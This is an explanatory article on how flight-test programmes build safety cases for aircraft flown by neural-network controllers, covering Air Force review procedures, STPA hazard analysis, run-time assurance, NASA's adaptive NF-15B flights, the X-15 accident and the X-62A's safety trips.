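# Safety cases for flight tests of aircraft flown by machine learning

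## How a test flight is made acceptable before the software is proven

A safety case, also called an assurance case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is acceptably safe under stated conditions. Flight-test programmes need one, or an equivalent document, to fly software that nobody has yet shown to be safe. This is usually the situation with a learned controller, which is flight software, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulation. NASA flew one in an F-15 research aircraft, and test teams have since put others in a business jet, fighters and uncrewed aircraft.

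The first difficulty is verification, which means checking that a system meets its requirements. For ordinary flight software, engineers write down each requirement, trace it to the lines of code that carry it out, and test those lines. They can't do this with a neural network, because training sets a large number of numerical weights that act together on every command, and no group of them corresponds to a requirement such as "do not descend below 10,000 feet". Testing the network until engineers are confident in it is also impractical. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that this would take hundreds of billions of hours for autonomous control. John Rushby of the research institute SRI argues that, without some prior assurance, completed flight hours give only weak confidence about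 the hours that follow.

Simulation helps, but a simulator is a model of the aircraft, and only flight shows where the model is wrong. A test team needs flight data to find out whether the controller works, but it has to justify calling the flight safe before it has that data. Teams therefore make the safety case for the flight rather than for the controller. They try to show that the crew and the aircraft will very probably return safely even if the controller flies badly.

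### What goes into a safety case

A safety case has a claim at the top, evidence at the bottom, and an argument that connects them. Rushby pictures it as a tree. The leaves are evidence about the system, such as test results, and reviewers judge how well each piece is known. The interior is reasoning, and reviewers check whether the smaller claims together logically entail the larger one. Rushby wants these reasoning steps to be simple, leaving the difficult work to the evidence. The argument also depends on assumptions, such as that the aircraft carries the same software version the team tested, and someone has to check each one.

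A small example, with invented figures, shows the shape. Take a single test point, meaning one planned manoeuvre within a flight: a learned controller will hold a level turn at 3 g for thirty seconds, at 20,000 feet above a test range. (The load factor, lift divided by weight, is what a pilot feels as multiples of g.) The claim is that this turn is acceptably safe, by day, with a pilot on board who can take over. Three smaller claims support it:

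- If the controller pulls too hard, an automatic disconnect removes it before the aircraft reaches 5 g. The evidence is a set of flights in which engineers fed the disconnect deliberately bad commands. The assumption is that the accelerometer reads correctly.
- If the controller rolls the aircraft into a dive, the pilot can recover above 10,000 feet. The evidence is a series of timed recoveries. The assumption is that the pilot is watching and can see the horizon.
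- The aircraft will not meet other traffic. The evidence is the range booking and the radar picture, and the assumption is that the aircraft stays on the range.

None of these depends on the network flying the turn well, which makes the approach attractive. But the safety case is only as good as the search for hazards. If the controller can do harm in a fourth way, say by rocking the aircraft violently while staying under 5 g, the tree has no branch for it.

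### The US Air Force test safety review

In the US Air Force, that search follows a fixed procedure and produces a document called a safety plan. The governing rule is Instruction 91-202, which the Air Force Test Center (2022) issued on 23 November 2022. The *412th Test Wing Test Safety Handbook* (Demsher, 2025) lists that edition among the current rules for Edwards Air Force Base in California, along with a supplement that the 412th Test Wing (2023), the flight-test wing at Edwards, wrote for its own use.

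The test team first identifies the hazards that the test creates and the ordinary risks of flying that it makes worse. Hazards from the first trials of a new system always count, because that system has no normal operations to compare with. For each hazard, the team fills in a form with the causes, the effect if nothing stops it, and two kinds of countermeasure. Controls prevent a cause from producing the hazard, and corrective actions prevent the hazard from leading to a mishap. In the invented turn above, a limit on the commanded bank angle would be a control against a dive, and the pilot's recovery from the dive would be a corrective action.

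The instruction also ranks the countermeasures. The team should first try to design the hazard out, which can mean not doing the test. Next, it should change how it runs the test, then add safety devices, then add warnings and live monitoring. It should rely on procedures and training where changes to the design or the method are impractical. The team must also define how the test approaches an unknown condition and when to stop. Where predictive analysis does not exist or is of doubtful validity, the team may need to build up in smaller steps from the known to the unknown, which is directly relevant to neural networks.

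The team then rates what risk remains with every countermeasure in place, by combining the severity of the most credible mishap with its probability.

| Chance of a mishap during the test | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | High | High | Medium | Low |
| 1% to 10% | High | High | Medium | Low |
| 0.1% to 1% | High | Medium | Low | Negligible |
| One in a million to 0.1% | Medium | Low | Negligible | Negligible |
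| Below one in a million | Low | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

"Catastrophic" covers a death, the loss of an aircraft or damage of at least 2.5 million dollars, though reviewers judge the loss of a smaller drone by its cost. For a crewed fighter, a mishap that starts with loss of control will usually be catastrophic, so the test can be rated medium risk only if the chance of a crash over the whole approved period is below one in a thousand. Nobody can measure that chance for an untried neural network. The Air Force Test Center concedes that numerical failure probabilities are hard to compute with confidence for new and often unproven systems, and its reviewers use descriptive definitions and engineering judgement alongside the numbers. A "medium" rating for a learned controller is therefore a judgement by experienced people, mostly about the disconnects, the pilot and the range.

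An independent safety review board checks the plan. Its members must have no stake in the test's success and no direct responsibility for writing the plan, and its chair must be outside the influence of the organisation that runs the test. The officer who will approve the test should normally stay away from the meeting to avoid influencing it. The board sets an overall risk level, which cannot be lower than that of the worst single hazard and is frequently higher, since the members must also allow for "unknown unknowns". A squadron commander can approve a low-risk test and a group commander a medium-risk one. A high-risk test needs the approval of the Test Center commander, who may delegate the decision in writing to a wing commander; Demsher lists a memorandum of August 2024 on that delegation. Approval always requires a signature and cannot be inferred from silence.

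The team must also follow the plan in flight. Crews fly from approved test cards, which set out the steps of each test point, and may not reorder them in a way that breaks the build-up. The team must halt the affected points if the aircraft exceeds a limit, if it behaves worse than the simulation predicted, if a planned mitigation fails, or if a hazard appears whose cause nobody fully understands. Only the approving officer or someone more senior can let those points resume. The simulation condition is the most demanding for a learned controller, because the controller usually trained in a simulator and a departure from prediction may mean that the network has met conditions it never trained on.

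The instruction has no special rule for software that its developers retrain between flights. If the safety argument in an approved plan relied mainly on the disconnect and the pilot, most of it still applies to the new network, but the team has to redo any part that relied on how the old network behaved in simulation.

The safety plan covers hazards and countermeasures well but contains less argument than a safety case. The form records which control addresses which cause. The board decides whether the controls together are enough. It must justify its overall rating in writing but need not lay out the reasoning as a tree.

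### Finding hazards when nothing breaks

In older methods of hazard analysis, engineers start with the components and work out how each might fail. This works well for a hydraulic pump but poorly for a neural network, which can issue a disastrous command while every part of the aircraft works as designed. These methods can miss hazards in conventional systems too. Rushby gives the example of MCAS, the automatic trim function on the Boeing 737 MAX. As far as anyone knew when he wrote, the software met its requirements in both fatal crashes, and the fault lay in a design that let one bad sensor push the nose down in routine flight.

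Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for that kind of failure. Hobbs and colleagues set out the method as follows. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the constraints that would keep the hazards away. They draw the system as a set of controllers and the things each one controls, with commands running one way and feedback the other. People belong in the diagram too: a pilot is a controller, and the pilot's mental picture of what the aircraft is doing can be out of date. Then they take each command in turn and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

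- The controller gives the command in the wrong situation.
- The controller fails to give it when the situation calls for it.
- The command goes on too long or stops too soon.
- The command comes too early or too late.

A pilot's command to disconnect the network is obviously dangerous if given late, with another aircraft close ahead. It can also be dangerous, less obviously, if given halfway through an avoidance manoeuvre, because it could cancel the turn that was preventing a collision. For each unsafe command, the analysts write scenarios that explain how it could come about, such as a display that updates slowly or two systems that each expect the other to act. They then derive design requirements from the scenarios.

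STPA produces requirements but no probabilities. A team can enter its findings in the causes column of the Air Force form, but they do not help the team choose a row in the risk table. The analysis also covers only the commands and feedback paths that the analysts remembered to draw in the diagram.

### The measures and what each one does

The same six countermeasures, described below, recur regularly in these programmes. Hobbs and colleagues applied STPA to a hypothetical test in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed leader, and their plan includes all six. Only one of them does much to make a network error less likely. The others limit the damage or help someone recover.

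**Reduced envelope.** The flight envelope is the range of speed, altitude, load factor and attitude in which an aircraft may fly. During experiments, the two test aircraft in the plan, the X-62A (a modified F-16) and a Learjet, stay within a smaller envelope inside the full one. The main benefit is room for recovery, because an aircraft that the network flies out of the smaller envelope is still well within what it can survive. This assumes that the gap between the envelopes is wide enough to allow recovery even at the fastest rate the aircraft could cross it. Lower speeds and loads also make some errors less harmful.

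**Automatic disconnect.** A safety trip switches off the experimental controller when a monitored quantity reaches its limit. The network has already erred by then, but the trip limits the harm by cutting the error short. It also makes recovery easier because the aircraft returns to its ordinary flying qualities, which the pilot knows. The trip cannot undo the attitude and speed in which the network left the aircraft, and it does not protect against dangers that no monitored limit covers, such as another aircraft nearby.

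A **safety pilot** watches the manoeuvre without flying it and can take control at any time. Hobbs and colleagues call the safety pilot the last line of safety. The pilot can recover the aircraft even in situations that nobody wrote into a monitor, but must notice, decide and act in time. In the Air Force ranking, a safety pilot is closest to procedures and training, which are at the bottom of the list. This is a reason to be wary of a plan that relies on the pilot for everything.

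A **geofence** is a boundary in the airspace that software keeps the aircraft inside or outside. If the network steers the aircraft off course, the aircraft stays over the range, where there are few people and little traffic to hit. This makes navigational errors less harmful, mainly to people outside the test, provided that the aircraft's position data is accurate and it turns early enough to avoid crossing the boundary.

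In a **live-virtual-constructive build-up**, the team tests first against a computer-generated aircraft (constructive), then against a human in a ground simulator (virtual), and only then against a real aircraft (live). In the first two stages, the test aircraft is in the air but its partner is only simulated by signals sent to it, so the two cannot collide and an error has minor consequences. Developers can fix the errors found in these stages, which makes them less likely once a second aircraft is present. This is the measure that improves the controller itself. It relies on the simulated partner resembling a real aircraft, which it does only in part. For example, a simulated leader leaves no wake for the wingman to fly through.

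**Time, weather and airspace.** The plan allows flights only by day and in visual meteorological conditions, when the weather is clear enough for pilots to avoid terrain and other aircraft by sight. It sets minimum and maximum altitudes and keeps other traffic away, except for a photo aircraft at a safe distance. If any other aircraft comes close, the safety pilot takes over until it has gone. These limits make recovery easier because the pilot can see, and they reduce potential harm because there is less to hit. However, a successful flight in clear weather is little evidence of how the same controller would perform in cloud.

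### The civil counterpart

American civil rules impose much the same restrictions in a different way, through experimental airworthiness certificates. A company that wants to try new equipment in an aircraft can seek one from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Research and development is the first purpose listed in *§ 21.191 Issue of experimental airworthiness certificates* in the eCFR, the government's online code. The FAA attaches operating limitations to suit the purpose, and they form part of the certificate, according to Midwest Flyer's *Understanding Experimental Aircraft Limitations*.

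Under the eCFR's *§ 91.305 Flight test areas*, flight tests must also take place over open water or sparsely populated areas, with light air traffic. In the 2019 wording in LegalFix's *§ 91.319*, an experimental aircraft must stay in an area that the FAA assigns until someone has shown that it is controllable at all its normal speeds and in all the manoeuvres it will perform, and that it has no hazardous operating characteristics or design features. The same section has long limited these aircraft to daytime flight under visual rules unless the FAA specifically authorises otherwise.

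Angle of Attack's *Aircraft Having Experimental Certificates* includes a notice of an amendment to the section published in July 2025. The FAA set 24 July 2026 as the effective date for that rule's changes to operating limitations. The limitations on an aircraft's own certificate matter as much as the section's general text.

Under the assigned-area rule, the safety argument depends on where the aircraft flies until there is evidence about the aircraft itself. The condition for leaving the area is harder to apply to a learned controller. A test pilot can explore a conventional aircraft's handling at the corners of its flight envelope and infer how it will handle between them. With a neural network, good behaviour at two tested conditions is weaker evidence about a third.

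### Run-time assurance: switching and filtering

Safety trips and geofences are both forms of run-time assurance, in which an independent monitor checks the controller's commands or the aircraft's state in flight and overrides the controller when the aircraft is close to breaking a safety limit. The idea predates neural networks in fighters. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student who lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision system then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the unreliable controller in this case, and the system worked without any model of why he had stopped flying.

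In a switching system, the monitor takes the primary controller out of the loop and substitutes a manoeuvre planned in advance. Some switching systems return control to the primary controller as soon as the danger has passed, while a latched system does so only once the aircraft meets set conditions. Hobbs and colleagues also classify the safety trips on their test aircraft as switching.

A safety filter intervenes less than a switching system does. It solves a small optimisation problem to find the safe command closest to the one the network gave. Suppose a wingman must stay at least 30 metres from its leader and the network commands a turn that would bring it to 20. A switching system would break away, while a filter would allow a shallower turn and leave the network in control. With either method, the monitor must act before the wingman reaches the limit, because at 35 metres it may already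 be closing too fast to turn away in time.

The choice between a switch and a filter affects the test data as well as the risk. A switch usually ends the test point, and the data recorded before it show the network flying alone. A filter lets the test point continue, but the data then show the combined effect of the network and the filter. Analysts need both the original and the altered commands to determine whether the network flew well or the filter corrected its errors.

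Run-time assurance is attractive for learned controllers because engineers can verify a simple monitor by established methods and need not repeat the work each time the network changes. The 2021 tutorial cautions that the guarantee relies on a mathematical model of the aircraft and fails if the real aircraft differs too much from it. It adds that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller, because the monitor enforces only the limits its designers thought to include.

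## Controllers that learn during the flight: NASA's F-15 and the Delft Citation

When developers retrain a network between flights, the test team can examine the finished version before take-off. The team cannot do this with a controller that learns during the flight, because its weights change depending on what the aircraft does. Only the learning rule, the starting weights and the limits around the network stay fixed.

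NASA worked on this problem with the NF-15B, a heavily modified two-seat F-15 at its Dryden Flight Research Center in California. In the Intelligent Flight Control System project, NASA wanted a controller that could keep a damaged aircraft flyable with no information about what had broken. The project's second-generation controller, which learned continuously during flight, flew in 2006.

### What the network adjusted

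A conventional controller generated most of the control commands. It used a reference model, a formula for how the aircraft should respond to a stick movement, to set the desired response. It then used a simplified model of the aerodynamics to calculate the control-surface positions that would produce that response. An ordinary feedback loop corrected the remaining error, and the neural network added a further correction for errors too large for that loop to handle well.

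There were in fact three small networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, with 7, 6 and 10 weights. Each one multiplied its inputs by its weights and added up the results. Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, give the output and the learning rule as:

U = WᵀB

dW/dt = −G(ZB + L|Z|W)

U is the correction, B the list of inputs, W the weights, and Z a signal computed from the difference between the reference model and the aircraft's actual motion. G sets the speed of learning, and the L term restrains the growth of the weights. The system repeated the calculation 80 times a second. When the error is zero, the weights stop changing but do not return to their starting values, so each manoeuvre begins with the weights from the previous one.

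The network had only 23 weights, so engineers could read each value after a flight and work out what it had done. They could not know the values beforehand, so they capped each weight and put a dead zone on the error signals to make the network ignore small errors. To size the dead zones, they flew a healthy simulated aircraft fairly aggressively and set each threshold at 120% of the errors they observed.

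### Failures that the crew could switch off

The project tested the network in flight against two simulated failures. One affected the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing that move with the angle of attack and help keep this aircraft stable. Engineers multiplied the normal canard response by a factor, from 1 (healthy) down to −0.5 in the 2006 flights and −1.75 later. At −1.75, the aircraft was close to unstable without the network. In the other failure, the software froze the left stabilator, one half of the horizontal tail, either at its trimmed position or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. A pitch command then produced half the expected pitching force and considerable unwanted roll.

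Both failures existed only in software, so switching off the experiment gave the pilot a healthy F-15 again. Much of the safety argument depends on this, but it applies only to the test, since disconnecting the network would not fix a stabilator that had really jammed. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues explain in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the team still ruled out larger simulated stabilator failures, because a sudden return to normal control would have jolted the aircraft too hard.

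### Limits and disconnects

The research controller could operate between 15,000 and 35,000 feet, and from 275 knots to Mach 0.95. The designers originally included supersonic flight but dropped it because of design difficulties and limited resources. Before engaging the system, the pilot chose one of two sets of limits on a cockpit display. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) lists the limits, and the table shows the most important ones.

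| Monitored quantity | Narrow set | Wide set |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | −4° to 12° | −4° to 12° |
| Sideslip angle | ±5° | ±5° |
| Bank angle | ±90° | ±180° |
| Roll rate | ±75° per second | ±300° per second |
| Pitch rate | ±45° per second | ±60° per second |
| Load factor | −1 to 2.1 g | −2 to 5 g |

If any quantity left its range, the aircraft automatically reverted to its conventional control laws and the control room received a flag. This is the kind of safety trip described in the previous section. It responds to the aircraft's motion, whatever the cause.

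The engineers designed a separate monitor, called a "floating limiter", to restrict the network's commands. The network ran on a single computer with no backup, so the team had to allow for a fault that sent an extreme command at high speed. A tight cap would have guarded against that fault, but it would also have prevented the large, slow correction that an aircraft with a jammed tail surface needs. The limiter had fixed outer boundaries and, inside them, a narrower window that followed the command. The network could change its command at any speed within the window and could shift the window slowly. If the command pushed against the window's edge, the limiter slowed it, and if the pushing persisted, the limiter disconnected the research system. A command that crossed an outer boundary disconnected the system at once.

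The crew could also disengage the system themselves. Bomben and colleagues count three ways for the pilot to do so but do not describe them. Engaging the system was deliberately slower and took up to 14 switch and button presses. The control room cleared each selection in advance and then checked it against the aircraft's instruments.

The team gathered direct evidence that the disconnect worked. Before evaluating each failure, pilots deliberately disengaged the system during 3 g turns, rolls with half the available stick movement, and rolling reversals at 3 g. The resulting jolts were mild. In the formation tests, the pilots flew two aircraft widths from the other aircraft, farther out than normal, to leave room for an unexpected disconnect.

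Structural loads needed a different safeguard. With one stabilator frozen, the other surfaces moved to unusual combinations of positions, which could overload one part of the airframe at speeds and load factors that were normally safe. The engineers tried to monitor the loads with an onboard model, but the flight computer did not have enough memory. Instead, they flew only manoeuvres with a predicted worst load of no more than 70% of the design limit and watched the loads from the control room. Most loads stayed below 70%, but a few aileron loads reached 84%. Bomben and colleagues later judged that the model would have been too inaccurate for an automatic monitor anyway.

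The build-up was equally cautious. Pilots first cleared the conventional research controller, then switched on the network with no failure, then added canard failures, and finally froze the stabilator. At each step they started with the mildest failure, and they flew each failure without adaptation before turning adaptation on.

### What the flights found

The network did best with the canard failure. At a multiplier of −0.5, one pilot noticed a tendency to oscillate in formation only without the network. The other found precise tracking easier with the network but larger corrections slightly harder. For later flights at −1.5, Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports a phase margin of 17 degrees without adaptation and 46 degrees with it. The phase margin is the extra lag that a control loop can absorb before it becomes unstable.

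The stabilator results were worse, and they matter more to a safety case. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports ratings on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst. A rating below 4 means good handling qualities, and a 7 falls in the lowest of the three usual levels. The table gives the ratings for precise formation flying.

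| Left stabilator frozen | Pilot | Network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|---|
| At trim | A | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 |
| At trim | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2° from trim | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4° from trim | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The two ratings of 7 reflect a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections are out of step with the aircraft's motion and reinforce it instead of stopping it. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation to particular weights. In the 2-degree case, the main contributor was a weight that fed roll information into the pitch command and had risen to 0.33. When they set this weight to zero in a mathematical model of the aircraft, the roll response looked normal again, but the aircraft pitched more when the pilot moved the stick sideways, an effect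 the weight had been reducing.

Moving another weight, in the roll network, from −0.15 to its cap of −0.5 could have stopped the oscillation with no apparent drawback. The weight hardly moved, because the roll errors were smaller than the dead zone even while the aircraft was oscillating. The dead zone was meant to stop the network from learning too much from small errors, but here it also blocked the errors the network needed to learn from.

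Pilot A flew the same failures with the same software and did not encounter the roll oscillation. The two pilots moved the stick differently, so the network learned different weights. This is a serious problem for a safety case, because a successful test point normally counts as evidence about the next flight of the same point, but here the result depended partly on how the pilot had flown.

The pilots were also learning. Pilot A's rating for the trimmed-position failure improved from 5 to 3 between two flights, even though the network was off in both. Bomben and colleagues suggest using guest pilots who have not practised on the smaller failures. That would give a cleaner measurement, but a less prepared pilot would then fly the most severe test, and the safety plan would have to allow for that.

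### The redesign

Burken and colleagues describe a second problem in the original design. One of the network's inputs was the output of the ordinary feedback loop, which rose and fell with the same error that drove the learning, so the weight on that input tended to grow in one direction. There was also a delay of four or five computing cycles, or about 50 to 60 milliseconds, between the network and the flight computer, so the network could not remove the error from a stick movement in time. The weight then grew and made the controller respond more strongly. If it grew enough, the aircraft would oscillate, which would create more error and make the weight grow faster still. The designers had used the weight caps and large dead zones to limit this growth.

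The redesigned version removed that input and used one smaller dead zone for each axis. It also slowed the learning during aggressive manoeuvres and let unused weights decay towards zero. In rolls from one bank angle to another with the stabilator jammed at trim, the largest roll-rate error was about 14 degrees per second without a network, about the same or worse with the original network, and 7 with the new one. The average rating for precise formation flying was 4 without a network, 5 with the original and 3 with the redesign. Those averages come from few ratings, and Burken and colleagues say a definitive rating for the earlier system would need more. The tracking errors, which do not depend on a pilot's opinion, show the same pattern.

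The outer safeguards (the trips, the disconnects and the pilot) did not have to change to cover both versions, even though one was clearly better to fly.

### Does a cap make the learning irrelevant?

A cap on the network's output limits how much it can add to the command. Even if the pilot and conventional controller can overpower that amount, the safety case may still need to address what the network has learned.

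This is right for a steady error. If a bad weight makes the network command as much left roll as the cap allows and hold it there, the team can test that case by feeding in the same command deliberately and checking that the pilot keeps control. The result is the same whichever weights produced the command. The team also has to check that enough control power remains, since a jammed stabilator has already used up some of it.

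Oscillation is harder, because it depends on how the network's output changes with the aircraft's motion. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a roll controller commands a correcting acceleration of 5 degrees per second squared for every degree per second of roll-rate error, and the correction takes effect 0.2 seconds late. Such a loop is stable if its gain (here 5) multiplied by the delay is less than π/2, so the gain can go up to about 7.9.

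Now suppose the network learns a weight that adds 4 to the gain, for a total of 9, and its output is capped at 10 degrees per second squared. When the error is half a degree per second, the network commands only 2 degrees per second squared, one fifth of the cap. But the loop is unstable, and each swing is bigger than the one before.

The cap eventually stops the oscillation from growing. As the swings get larger, the cap clips the network's contribution and the effective gain falls back towards 5. By a standard approximation for clipped signals, the roll rate settles into a swing of about 4 degrees per second in each direction, with a full cycle every 0.8 seconds. That would probably be a nuisance at 20,000 feet with nothing nearby, but it could be dangerous two aircraft widths from another jet. The roll rate is also far below the 75 degrees per second at which the F-15's narrower limits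 would have disconnected the system.

This favourable result depends on two further assumptions. The first is that the aircraft is stable without the network. If damage has made it unstable and the network is holding it steady, clipping takes away that help when the motion is largest. The second is that the pilot does not add to the oscillation. The cap on the network does not limit the pilot's inputs, so late corrections by the pilot can make the oscillation grow well beyond what the network could cause alone.

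The NF-15B flights showed the same weakness. The roll oscillation occurred even though every weight had a cap, and in the 2-degree case one of the pitch weights was already at its limit of −0.5. The floating limiter was a poor defence against the oscillation because it was designed to let small, quick commands through. It disconnected the system a few times during aggressive flying, but Bomben and colleagues do not present it as a detector of oscillation.

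Burken and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that the tracking error and the weights remain bounded in the adaptive design. The error in the invented example is bounded too, though. Such a proof rules out unlimited growth within the mathematical model, but the crew also needs the bound to be small compared with the distance to the nearest aircraft.

The network's weights also depend on how long it has been learning. Bosworth describes a test at a canard multiplier of −1.5 in which the pilot moved the stick back and forth at increasing speed, then repeated the motion without resetting the weights. The weights kept changing, one reached its cap, and the loop gain continued to rise. If this had gone on, it could eventually have made the aircraft's structure vibrate. The adaptation did not measure the remaining stability margin, so it would have responded only once oscillations started. A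 team could limit the build-up by resetting the weights before every test point, but it would then learn less about how the system behaves over a long flight.

A cap therefore supports the part of the safety case about sudden or steady bad commands. For oscillation, the team needs evidence about the range of weights the network can reach, a monitor that detects oscillation, or enough space for a pilot to recover. Leaving space to recover worked in the F-15 partly because Pilot B could fly less aggressively, which he reported made the tendency to oscillate disappear in the tracking task. A pilot holding a tight formation has to fly more aggressively.

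### The X-15 accident

The adaptive controller and the pilot of an X-15 rocket plane had already failed together in a fatal crash in November 1967. The controller had no neural network, but it adjusted itself in flight. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, a NASA review, calls the crash the only aerospace accident that killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

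The aircraft went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly Mach 5, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*. Shortly before, the flight controller on the ground had told the pilot, Major Michael Adams, that he was in good shape. Adams then reported a spin. The aircraft recovered from the spin into an inverted dive, and seven seconds later the adaptive controller began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces to their limits at maximum speed. The accelerations incapacitated Adams, who died when the aircraft broke up or when it hit the ground.

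The adaptive controller began oscillating after the spin had started, so the oscillation did not cause the spin. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the accident board's recommendations concerned the people: a heading indicator in the control room and medical screening of pilots for vertigo. But the controller also failed when the pilot most needed it. A safety case that counts the pilot and the controller as separate protections has to consider that a single flight condition could defeat both.

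The programme already knew something of this danger. *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System*, by NASA's Flight Research Center, records trouble with structural resonance and with the maximum speed of the control-surface actuators during pre-flight development. Decades later, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reproduced the anomalous behaviour with a detailed simulation of the aircraft and its controller. This suggests engineers can find this kind of failure on the ground if they simulate the right conditions, although those conditions are much easier to choose when they know what happened.

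### Learning in other aircraft

NASA's Langley Research Center later flew learning controllers on a remotely piloted vehicle, the E1. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) describes its "safety mode", in which the remote pilot's stick moves the control surfaces directly. In the fully autonomous mode, the pilot has no control but can switch back to the safety mode at any time. With nobody on board, a late intervention endangers the vehicle, the ground crew and other users of the airspace. The safety argument also relies on the pilot being able to fly the aircraft from the ground by direct control.

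Researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands have worked on reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and reward, for the PH-LAB, a Cessna Citation business jet. Konatala and colleagues have since flown online reinforcement learning on that aircraft. An earlier simulation study, *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2022), shows what moving from simulator to aircraft involves. Its controller commanded the elevator, ailerons and rudder 100 times a second in a detailed model built from PH-LAB flight data. The model included limits on the control surfaces and a lag in their movement, but assumed perfect sensors.

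The F-15 gives some idea of which simplifications matter, because sensor noise did not noticeably harm its network's learning but the delay between computers did. The Delft controller has a different design, so it could well be more or less sensitive to noise. Still, a team preparing to fly any such controller would want to measure the complete delay on the real aircraft first.

Lockheed Martin has flown an adaptive system, the Smart Adaptive Flight Control Environment (SAFE), on the X-62A with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demos Revolutionary Adaptive Flight Control* describes real-time corrections to the baseline controller and a "learn-on-the-fly" capability. But it lists online learning, intended to deal quickly with control errors, as part of the next iteration, so it is unclear how much the version in these flights learned in the air.

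The announcement describes the system's purpose and the aircraft, but gives no output caps, disconnect limits, crew roles or test results. Lockheed Martin does not explain how SAFE worked with the X-62A's automatic safety trips. The company calls SAFE a "bolt-on" that suits any aircraft's control laws. NASA's experience is a reason for caution about that claim. The F-15 team's adaptive controller needed significant tuning to work across the flight envelope, and Bomben and colleagues acknowledge that this contradicts the promise of coping with unforeseen failures.

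## The X-62A: AI agents in dogfights under automatic safety trips

Lockheed Martin flew SAFE on an F-16 that had been a testbed for unproven flight controls long before it carried a neural network. The US Air Force received the aircraft in 1995 under the name VISTA and used it to imitate other aircraft, including the F-22, so that test pilots could learn how a design would handle. Some experimental control laws handle badly, so the aircraft needed protection against them. More than two decades later, the Air Force Test Pilot School relied on the same protection when it let learned controllers fly dogfights.

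### A second set of flight controls

The X-62A has an experimental flight control system, the Variable Stability System, which can make it handle like a different aircraft. *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* (2022), by Calspan, the contractor that helps run the aircraft, explains that the experimental software works alongside the original F-16 flight control computer and does not replace it. A diagram in the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School's *VISTA Software Enabled Control Overview* shows the two systems side by side, with a switch for the pilot to disengage the experimental one and a set of monitors that can disengage it automatically.

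The safety pilot sits in the rear seat and, according to FlightGlobal, has full command of the aircraft and manages the experimental set-up. The person evaluating the experiment sits in the front seat.

A learned controller, which these programmes call an AI agent, is part of the experimental side. Que Harris, a flight controls engineer at Lockheed Martin, called its place there a "sandbox" in a programme video covered by The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. The agent sends commands as if to a simulated model of the aircraft, so engineers can replace it without changing the F-16's own controls. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that engineers switched between two programmes' agents in minutes.

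The Test Pilot School's overview, written when the experimental computer had a 233 MHz Pentium processor, already classed that computer as not critical to flight safety. Engineers could change its software in less than an hour with little paperwork. Most of the safety argument depends on this classification. A computer can steer an aircraft without being critical to its safety, provided that something else reliably takes control when the computer errs.

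The Air Force's later publicity uses the word differently. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, counts more than 100,000 lines of "flight-critical" software changes. The word is fair, since the software did move the control surfaces, but the team could change so much code so quickly only because the safety of the flight did not depend on every line being right.

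### From limit to handover

The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that the aircraft monitors more than 200 limits, that the system was "originally proven in the late 1990s", and that the 2022 upgrade left its core unchanged. A safety trip proceeds as follows:

1. The aircraft approaches a limit, and the monitor reacts before the aircraft has gone past what it can withstand.
2. The monitor disengages the experimental system. The F-16's own flight controls take over the control surfaces, and the agent's commands no longer have any effect.
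3. The aircraft stabilises. It starts from whatever attitude, speed and rate of turn the agent left it in, so this takes time.
4. The safety pilot takes control and flies the aircraft back to a normal condition.

Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and a safety pilot in the dogfight programme, told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly improve. He found this disconcerting but said the trips protect the aircraft very well.

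The aircraft loses altitude during that delay. In a hypothetical case, an agent puts the aircraft into a dive 40 degrees below the horizon at 800 feet per second, so it loses about 510 feet every second. If three seconds pass between the trip and the start of the pilot's pull-up, the aircraft loses more than 1,500 feet, and the pull-up itself will use more. Although the trip worked perfectly in this example, the crew is safe only if the test started high enough.

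The Air Force's announcements do not list the 200 limits. Calspan says that the aircraft can disengage the experimental system when it detects unsafe commands, so the monitors check the controller's commands as well as the aircraft's motion. The NF-15B's trips, which limited quantities such as angle of attack, roll rate and load factor, are a reasonable guide to the motion limits. A list of 200 must go well beyond those, and probably also covers faults in the experimental computers and their sensors. Hobbs and colleagues describe the trips on such test aircraft as defining a constrained part of the flight envelope, so the trips and the reduced envelope are in effect a single safety measure.

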